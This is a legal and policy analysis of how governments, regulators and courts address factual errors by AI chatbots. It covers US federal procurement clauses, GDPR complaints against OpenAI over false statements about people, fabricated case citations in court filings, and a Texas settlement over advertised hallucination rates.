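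The version GSA issued in late September drops most references to those principles. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually.

| Date | Text | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319 | Models must be truthful |
| March 2026 | GSA's first draft | Commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles |
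| May 2026 | Energy Department clause | Reasonably designed processes to promote factual output |
| June 2026 | GSA's second draft | Ensure compliance, with no qualification |
| September 2026 | GSA's issued clause | Reasonable efforts to make models answer factually |

The softer standard is more realistic, but it makes a breach harder to prove, because an agency that finds a false answer must also show that the contractor's efforts were inadequate. The softer standard arguably does not apply to the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, since that duty has its own "must" in GSA's final text.

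GSA also kept the power to run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and to suspend its use at any time. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model's output less truthful. This notice covers changes to the product, so it would not reveal individual false answers. Unlike the Energy Department's letter, the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that some of those who had commented on the drafts welcomed it but still worried about how it would work in practice.

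The Pentagon took a different approach the next day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that keeps the Unbiased AI Principles, requires compliance with them and provides template language that each part of the department can adapt. A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore make each of them a different promise about the model's accuracy.

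### Accuracy and the dispute over political bias

Under M-26-04, agencies may ask for accuracy scores, but the memo does not specify a method for judging whether an answer is true, a test, or a passing score. Vendors can therefore report whichever measure makes their model look best.

There are reasons for leaving the testing method open. The executive order directed the budget office to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive, and a tool that summarises cyberattacks needs a different test from a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. Under a single federal standard of truth, each administration could also define what counts as true. But the memo could at least have required agencies to test chatbots on the agencies' own regulations and count the wrong answers, which would avoid most contested questions.

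The order also makes the political argument that ideology makes models less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says that biased outputs driven by ideologies such as DEI come "at the cost of accuracy". The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, an error it attributes to training that put DEI requirements first.

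The example supports part of the argument, since a picture that misrepresents the Founding Fathers is inaccurate and a developer's training choices can cause such errors. But the theory of Kalai and colleagues explains invented birthdays without reference to ideology. A developer could remove every political preference from a model without making it better at responding "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. M-26-04 notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

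Combining factual errors with complaints about bias also makes the error reports harder to interpret. The order objects to models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers have studied extensively. One employee might report an answer about systemic racism as ideological, while another might report a model's refusal to discuss the research as untruthful. If both complaints go to the same inbox as a report about the wrong record-keeping period, the total number of reports is a poor measure of how often the model gets facts wrong. To measure that, vendors would have to separate factual errors from complaints about bias, which M-26-04 does not require.

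The memo also does not require agencies or vendors to publish the reports. Under the Energy Department's clause, the government receives summaries when it asks for them, so the public may learn nothing about the errors even when the reporting system works as intended. In a prominent case in early 2026, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the decision to a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The case shows that the government will stop using an AI company's products, but not that it will do so because of false outputs.

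## ChatGPT and the accuracy rule in European data protection law

Unlike the US purchasing rules, which protect the federal government as a customer, European data protection law protects the person a false answer describes, even if that person has never used a chatbot. The GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information, true or false, about an identifiable living person. It does not apply to a wrong election date or an invented fare policy.

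Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which they use it. The law therefore does not require every statement to be true, and much of the dispute over ChatGPT concerns which steps are reasonable and what purpose a general chatbot has.

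Other articles let individuals enforce the principle. A person can ask an organisation what data it holds about them and where the data came from (Article 15), and can demand that it correct inaccurate data (Article 16) or, in some circumstances, erase data (Article 17). National regulators investigate complaints and can impose fines.

### Why the rule fits language models badly

If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, she can ask for a copy of her file and point out the mistake, and a clerk can correct it by changing one field. A language model has no such field. It consists of billions of numbers, from which it calculates a likely next word. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, at a hearing in April 2024 that ChatGPT's model does not rely on a database, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). When DeepSeek-V3 gave three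 different wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, none of them was a stored entry that someone could correct.

Erasure may not help either. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, there is no date to erase, and the model will go on guessing. That person would gain more from a model that had learnt to answer "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues want better tests to encourage.

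Some false statements do have a source, such as a false accusation that a model picked up from a website, and in those cases there is source text to remove. A person could use the right of access to find out whether a false statement about them has such a source, but only if the provider can trace what its training text contained about them.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, and that people can therefore exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. This dispute matters less than it seems for a person harmed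 by a false answer, because an answer that names them is personal data on either view.

### Italy's order to offer corrections

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It acted after a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, but it also objected that ChatGPT's information about people did not always match the facts. Its other concerns were what OpenAI told people about the use of their data, the legal basis for training on that data, and the lack of age checks.

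The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of April before the ban could be lifted. The condition on accuracy required OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who did not use ChatGPT, a tool to have inaccurate data about them in the chatbot's output corrected. If correction was technically impossible, they had to be able to have the data erased.

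OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month. It had published a privacy notice, added an age check and created a form for objections and deletion requests. On correction, it said only that it was continuing its research and that people could use the form or send an email. The order quickly changed other parts of the product but did not produce a reliable way to correct false answers.

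OpenAI later said that it first tries to correct an inaccuracy about a person through further training, and that if the model's complexity makes this impossible, it blocks that person's information from ChatGPT's output.

In January 2024 the Garante formally charged OpenAI with several breaches, including one of the accuracy principle. OpenAI responded that it had warned users about inaccurate output since launch, had published its own accuracy tests and was investing heavily in improvement. It also cited research in which its models hallucinated less than its main competitors' models. That comparison is relevant to whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps in general, but it does not help a particular person who wants a false statement corrected.

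### The fine and its annulment

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Accuracy is not among the violations listed in the later judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, although news coverage often treats the case as covering everything the Garante had criticised since 2023.

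| Alleged breach | Charged in January 2024 | Fined in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach | Yes | Yes |
| No proven legal basis for training before processing began | Yes | Yes |
| Inadequate privacy information | Yes | Yes |
| No age checks | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to run the 2023 information campaign as ordered | Yes | Yes |
| Inaccurate personal data | Yes | No |

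The Garante probably passed the accuracy charge to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become its recognised EU base on 15 February 2024, and the Garante claimed power only over breaches completed before then. It announced in *ChatGPT, the Italian Data Protection Authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) that it had sent the case files to the Irish regulator to examine possible continuing breaches. ChatGPT was still making false statements about people, and OpenAI itself had argued that any remaining accuracy problems were a matter for Ireland.

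On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The court held that a pending case must move to that regulator unless the original authority has already made a final decision, and the Garante had decided nine months too late. The court rejected the distinction between completed and continuing breaches, partly because a judge would have to examine the merits just to find out which authority had jurisdiction. It did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds.

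The judgment therefore neither clears OpenAI nor settles whether a hallucination about a person breaches the GDPR. The Garante has temporarily removed its decision from its website. An appeal was possible when the court ruled, but the law firm ADVANT Nctm's June analysis, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), mentions none. The firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining issues. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, states that no other European data protection authority had issued a decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

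### The wrong date of birth

The privacy group noyb filed a narrower complaint with Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) identifies as Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who co-founded noyb. The group objected that ChatGPT made up dates instead of telling users that it lacked the information.

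noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the man's date of birth, saying that correction was impossible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but this would block all information about him. That spring, OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected inaccuracies through further training where possible. The two answers are compatible, but a date of birth is one of the simplest corrections a person could request.

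If a politician could have ChatGPT block every mention of him because it got his birthday wrong, users would also lose accurate information about his public record. A filter that blocked only questions about his birthday would be more proportionate, if OpenAI could make one work reliably.

The complaint also concerned the man's access to his data. When he requested it, OpenAI provided only account information, according to datenschutz notizen's *A closer look at noyb's complaint against OpenAI*. He could not tell whether the wrong date came from a website or the model had invented it. A lawyer for noyb argued that OpenAI could at least have kept records of its training data, which would have given some idea of the sources.

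Austria's authority passed the complaint to Ireland's regulator in September 2024. Similar complaints have also moved slowly. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reported that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained about invented biographical details, and that Poland's authority had been investigating ChatGPT since September 2023 without reaching a decision by March 2025.

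### The false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* points out that nobody has established how ChatGPT got those details.

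The true details made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who knew Holmen's family would have had more reason to believe it. There is no sign that it spread before he complained. The complaint, which Fortune (2025) quotes, refers to the harm he could suffer if the answer leaked or if ChatGPT repeated it to people in his community. Defamation law generally requires that the false statement has reached someone else, but the accuracy principle does not, so Holmen could act before he lost a friend or a job because of the story.

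On 20 March 2025 noyb announced a complaint on his behalf to Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, which also applies the GDPR. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing the complaint, but that it concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved accuracy.

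In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, because it now searches the web when users ask about people. But noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model and that the GDPR covers internal data as well as published answers. This argument is hard to assess. OpenAI can delete the original conversation, which is an ordinary record, but if the model put the story together from common features of crime reports, the model may contain no false statement about Holmen to remove. The stronger point is that web search gives the model better material but may not stop it from inventing a story about someone on whom the search finds nothing.

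A year later, Datatilsynet had not issued a decision, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Under the one-stop shop, Ireland's regulator would probably lead this case too. It would then be responsible for most of the open questions about ChatGPT and accuracy, but it has not yet published a ruling that shows how it interprets the law.

### Whether a warning is enough

Both noyb complaints challenge OpenAI's reliance on the notice under the chat window that advises users to check important information. OpenAI treats such notices as part of its compliance. noyb argues that a company cannot avoid a legal duty by saying that it may fail to meet it.

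The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which national regulators had set up in 2023 to coordinate their investigations, largely sided with noyb on this point in May 2024. It accepted that OpenAI processes data to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate facts, and that the system's reliance on probability can produce made-up output. But it said the accuracy principle still applies because users are likely to believe what ChatGPT states about people. The taskforce concluded that warnings help to meet the GDPR's separate duty of transparency but are not sufficient for accuracy. These views were preliminary and not binding, and the taskforce did not explain which further measures would be sufficient.

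The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more weight to the purpose a model is used for. In a 2024 consultation, it compared a model that helps game designers invent storylines, whose outputs need not be accurate, with one that summarises customers' complaints, whose outputs must be. It kept this position after the consultation. The ICO also distinguishes legal accuracy from statistical accuracy, which is the share of a system's outputs that are right. A model with a low error rate can still make a serious false statement about one person.

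The purpose test is sensible as long as regulators look at how people use a product. A novelist who asks for a story about a murderer wants fiction, while Holmen asked a factual question about a real man. If the provider's description decided the purpose, any company could avoid the rule by calling its chatbot a creative tool. OpenAI would now find that description difficult to defend, since ChatGPT searches the web for answers and the European Commission has designated it as a search engine.

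Some regulators have suggested more practical measures. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) describes 2025 guidance from Sweden's data protection authority, which recommends basing answers on retrieved documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. A confidence threshold could stop a chatbot from stating a birthday when its confidence in the answer is low, but it would be less useful against errors that the model makes with high confidence.

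Read literally, noyb's position is that companies must not use a system to generate data about people unless the results are accurate, a standard no current model could meet. The words "every reasonable step" support a less absolute duty, under which a provider would have to train its model to decline more often, offer a working correction procedure and act quickly on serious reports. On that reading, OpenAI's notice is useful but does not excuse it from taking these steps.

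### The case for a legal duty to tell the truth

Three Oxford scholars, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed a much wider duty in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual mistakes, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little damage, but they argue that over many years such answers could degrade science, education and the shared knowledge that democratic debate depends on.

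The accuracy principle would do little about careless speech, most of which is not about an identifiable person. Wachter and colleagues also looked for duties to tell the truth in human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and EU liability law, and found only limited ones for particular sectors. They proposed a duty for providers to reduce careless speech and to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. They based it on the standards that already apply to scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case over defamatory suggestions in Google's search box.

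Requiring accuracy is dangerous because somebody has to decide what is true. Informed people disagree about politics, history and ethics, and a government that can punish falsehood could use that power against its critics. President Trump's order on "truth-seeking" AI shows how easily a demand for accuracy can get mixed up with a political argument. Democratic processes would not remove the danger, since a majority can be wrong about a fact.

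This is a good reason to limit the duty, but not to reject it. Nobody disputes that Holmen is innocent, and a person's date of birth is not a matter of ideology. A legislature could require providers to take reasonable care over statements that anyone can check against a reliable record, and leave contested questions alone. It could also count declining to answer as compliance. This duty would be less ambitious than the one Wachter and colleagues propose, and it would miss much of the bias that worries them. Their forecast of long-term damage to knowledge is also hard to test, so it is a weaker basis for legislation than the errors that have already harmed people.

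### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues, three legal scholars at Glasgow and Sheffield, think regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. Their theory, the "accuracy paradox", is that efforts to make AI more accurate can increase misplaced trust and draw attention away from harms that involve no false statement. They want regulators to add other safeguards, and do not object to better accuracy as such.

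*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the argument about trust in more detail. Users see that a system is usually right, assume that each answer is right, and stop checking. The remaining errors then do more damage, even if they make up only 0.1% or 0.2% of answers.

A more accurate chatbot could lead a user to accept more false answers if it makes her check less. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a user checks 80% of the answers and catches every error among those. She accepts 40 false answers. If a better model gets 20 wrong and she stops checking altogether, she accepts only 20. She would be worse off only if she had been checking more than 90% of the answers, or if her new confidence led her to ask many more questions or riskier ones. The effect is therefore most plausible for careful professionals. People who never checked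 much are safer with a more accurate model.

The argument that chatbots can cause harm without stating falsehoods is stronger. A chatbot can mislead by flattering a user, leaving out an opposing view or recommending a product in what looks like neutral advice. Li and colleagues mention users who reported that ChatGPT had steered them towards a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed this to hallucination. Such a recommendation can mislead even if every detail about the product is correct, and the GDPR's right to correction then offers no remedy because there is no inaccurate fact to correct.

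But this shows only that accuracy rules are incomplete, not that they cause the other harms. Li and colleagues count flattery and oversimplification as hallucination, so their conclusion that accuracy cannot cure it follows partly from their definition. Some of their evidence also concerns AI use in general. For example, they cite an experiment with 293 writers in which stories written with AI help were more alike. The experiment did not compare more and less accurate models, so we cannot tell from it whether the pursuit of accuracy made the stories similar.

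Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scores reward guessing. A regulator who demanded a minimum score could therefore cause chatbots to invent more personal details, such as birthdays. The GDPR does not encourage guessing in this way, because a chatbot that admits it does not know who Holmen is has said nothing inaccurate about him.

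## Fabricated citations in court filings and government documents

Invented citations became the best-documented kind of AI error mainly because they are easy to check. An opposing lawyer, a judge or a journalist can usually find out in minutes whether a cited document exists, without any access to the model. The murder conviction that ChatGPT invented for Arve Hjalmar Holmen was much harder to deal with. More than a year later, no regulator had decided what OpenAI should do about it.

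Software can do part of the checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. Scientific references can be checked in a similar way. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Bad medical advice would be much harder to audit because it often leaves nothing to look up.

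### From one brief to more than 2,300 decisions

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The software developer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

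Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database listed 719 around the start of 2026, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October. The total reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) in the American Bar Association's magazine.

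Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. It also includes some in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Many of the decisions punished nobody, and an entry may record only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

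The database misses errors that nobody noticed and those that a court dealt with informally. For example, the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English judgment on the subject, mentions a barrister who had put invented cases into papers for a County Court hearing. The judge there accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers. The High Court learnt of this because she disclosed it when she was in trouble over other invented cases. The database also has better coverage of the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

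The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered.

Most people caught submitting fabricated citations to courts are representing themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries on Vaquill's count. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list of confirmed and suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were small or had a single lawyer.

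### What courts require lawyers to declare

Some US courts require parties to disclose that they used AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas, in local rules dated September 2024, requires anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The judge can then order the party to identify the passages prepared with AI. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil courts in England and Wales, quotes this rule and others from abroad.

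Other courts require confirmation that someone checked the citations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered everyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing in his cases to certify that they have verified "each and every citation to the law or the record". They must also name the tool, explain how they used it and identify the text it generated. The order also applies to people without a lawyer. In New South Wales, anyone who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case.

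The English High Court instead relied on duties that lawyers already had. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister acted for a man who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. She cited five cases that did not exist, and when the council's solicitor pointed this out, she drafted a reply that dismissed the citations as "cosmetic errors". The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. This duty follows from older rules against misleading the court and making points that are not properly arguable. The court added that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure their lawyers comply.

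English courts distinguish between errors and deliberate deception when they choose a penalty. A person is in contempt of court only if they know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. But a court can make a negligent lawyer pay the costs of the mistake and can refer the lawyer to their regulator. The barrister in *Ayinde* and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay £2,000. The High Court thought that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about not using AI. It could therefore have started contempt proceedings against her, but decided not to.

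| Rule | What the judge learns from the filing | What the judge still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Northern District of Texas) | AI helped to prepare the brief | Whether anyone checked the citations |
| Certification (Judge Arteaga) | Which text AI generated, with which tool, and that the signatory vouches for every citation | Whether the certificate is true |
| Existing duties (*Ayinde*) | Who takes responsibility for the document | Whether AI was involved, and whether anyone checked |

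In one of the five cases, the barrister cited *El Gendi v Camden* with a reference number that belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. A disclosure of AI use would have given the judge a reason to look up the citation, and a certificate would have been a false statement that a single search could expose. But both US rules apply only to people who used AI, and the barrister denied using it. She later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. People in that position would not know they had anything to declare. Requiring a certificate for every filing, whatever tools the lawyer used, would avoid this problem.

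In the same document, the barrister also wrote that the law requires councils to house people during a review, whereas the statute only allows them to. Checking whether the cited cases exist would not have caught this mistake.

After *Ayinde*, the Civil Justice Council considered whether to add a disclosure rule. Its working group argued in February 2026 that AI was becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers would soon struggle to tell when they had used it. The group also argued that courts would have to decide which uses counted, and that declarations might lead to more questions and delay. The final report in October kept this position for pleadings and legal arguments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The report recommended a new practice direction, which would supplement the court rules, to clarify lawyers'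 responsibility for checking AI output.

The council did want declarations for evidence. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would have to give details if it had influenced theirs. It makes sense to treat evidence differently, because a judge can look up a cited case but can't check whether a witness's account is in his own words.

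### Errors in government documents

Governments have made the same mistake. A few days after the council's report, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article, attributes the reference to an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's own account "unsatisfactory".

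Fabricated citations can also end up in judges' rulings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Chuck Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, criticised two judges for publishing faulty rulings. An invented case in a ruling is worse than one in a brief, because the ruling decides the dispute and other courts may follow it.

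In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed a system for penalising welfare recipients. After a University of Sydney academic noticed that some of the sources did not exist, Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The following year South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI after journalists found references in it that did not exist.

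In court, the opposing party has a reason to check a filing's citations. Haringey's solicitor looked for the five missing cases because his client stood to gain if they were fake. A policy paper usually has no such reader before publication, and the errors in Australia and South Africa came to light because the documents were public and an outsider checked them. Nobody outside government could have checked a confidential briefing. Scientific papers have reviewers, but Yin found that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the invented references.

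The consequences have also been less strict than in court. Australia got some of its money back, and its AI plan for the public service, published in November 2025, set out what the government expects of outside providers that use AI. South Africa's withdrawal removed the bad references but did not in itself create a rule for the next draft. Governments could follow Judge Arteaga's approach by having a named official or consultant certify, before publication, that someone has opened every source and confirmed that it supports the text.

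### The burden on careful users

The Texas rule requires a lawyer who uses AI to find cases to disclose this on the first page, even if she reads each case before citing it. A judge or client may take the disclosure as a sign of careless work. A lawyer who copies a bad citation from an old brief does not have to disclose anything. Critics of such rules argue that the existing duty to verify is enough, since it covers both lawyers regardless of the tools they use. According to Vaquill, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule and decided against it.

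This is a good argument against disclosure alone, but a much weaker one against certification, because a careful lawyer has already checked her sources and only has to add a sentence saying so. Unlike the accuracy notice for the general public in New York's vetoed bill, a certificate also puts the duty to check on someone who can look up each source.

Lawyers' existing duties have not been enough on their own to prevent fabricated citations. They already applied when the lawyers in Charlotin's database filed their papers, and courts enforce them unevenly. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy case in which a dissenting judge wanted to penalise a lawyer for an "astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence".

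Most cases of fabricated citations in court filings involve people without lawyers, who are not bound by professional duties. They must not knowingly mislead a court, but many do not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment. Having to state on a form whether they had looked up each case would at least warn them. The Civil Justice Council's working group accepted that a declaration could alert the court to possible errors, though it noted that litigants might ignore the requirement. The group had no mandate to make rules for people without lawyers, and its final report called for urgent work on guidance.

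The Ninth Circuit took a narrower approach in June 2026. In *Lnu v. Blanche* it fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. Requiring certification only from the firm at fault spares careful firms, but it doesn't protect anyone from a firm's first mistake. The court indicated that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the record.

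Lawyer Ex Machina's newsletter *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports another proposal, Shay Elbaum's suggestion that anyone who cites an unpublished case should have to attach a copy. This would catch most honest mistakes, because a person looking for a copy of a fabricated case would discover that there isn't one. It would not have stopped the lawyers in *Mata*, who supplied copies that ChatGPT had written.

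### Whether the rules have reduced errors

The number of new cases has started to fall. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. This is plausible, since models improved greatly over the same period in how often they decline to answer. The fall is little evidence that court rules made the difference.

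The fall may also shrink as Charlotin adds more cases to the database. Subtracting the four figures for 2026 from the total leaves about 940 cases from earlier years, but the database listed only 719 around the start of 2026. He must have added some 200 older decisions since then, and he will probably find more from recent months as well.

The longer trend does not show whether court rules work either, because lawyers were using AI more while more courts were adopting rules. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

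A fall in invented cases could also hide a rise in errors that are harder to spot. A real case may not support the point for which a lawyer cites it, or a higher court may have overturned it. A lookup tool would pass both citations because the cases exist. Hicks points to tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client did not need to give up.

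Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but he filed nonexistent quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. If a rule had required him to certify only that the cases were real, he could have done so truthfully for both filings.

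A proper test would compare the share of filings that contain errors in similar courts with and without a rule. Oliver Roberts has proposed that US courts report every AI-related sanction to their central administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina. That would improve on a database that one researcher assembles from referrals and searches, but it would still omit errors that courts forgave or never noticed.

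## State attorneys general and claims about chatbot reliability

A hospital that buys software to summarise patient records can't check every summary against the chart, because then the software would save no time. It therefore relies on what the seller says about accuracy. US states police such sales claims under general consumer protection laws, many of them decades older than generative AI. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can investigate and sue companies under these laws.

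State consumer protection laws mainly prohibit deception. A company that advertises accuracy it cannot support misleads its buyers, whether or not a particular answer harms anyone. In April 2024, Massachusetts's attorney general warned that misrepresenting an AI system's reliability could violate the state's consumer protection act, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Many states also prohibit unfair practices and the marketing of defective products, and require companies to warn of risks. Those rules can apply to what a chatbot does even if its provider never made a claim about accuracy.

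### The Pieces settlement

In September 2024 Texas reached the first state settlement over generative AI under a consumer protection act, with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries for doctors and nurses. The company had recently announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

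Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. Attorney General Ken Paxton's office alleged that these claims were false, misleading or deceptive under a 1973 Texas law. Its investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Texas did not announce its own estimate of the rate.

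The advertised rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. If Pieces counted hallucinations per summary, its 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe ones. If it counted them per statement, and a typical summary contained 20 statements, the summaries could contain more than a thousand. Both figures presumably exclude mistakes that Pieces considered minor, since they cover only "critical" or "severe" hallucinations.

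A rate this low is also difficult to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

Pieces denied breaking the law. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had accurately reported its hallucination rate on its own severity scale, and that the industry had no common scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said covered only the hallucination rate and did not mention safety. The lack of a common scale is a fair point, but it gives sellers more reason to explain their own.

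The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that needs a court's approval (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*). It lasts five years. If Pieces uses a measure of accuracy in its marketing, it must clearly disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it. Pieces can instead have an independent auditor assess its product and substantiate the claim (Goodwin, *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company*, 2024). Some summaries wrongly describe the audit as compulsory.

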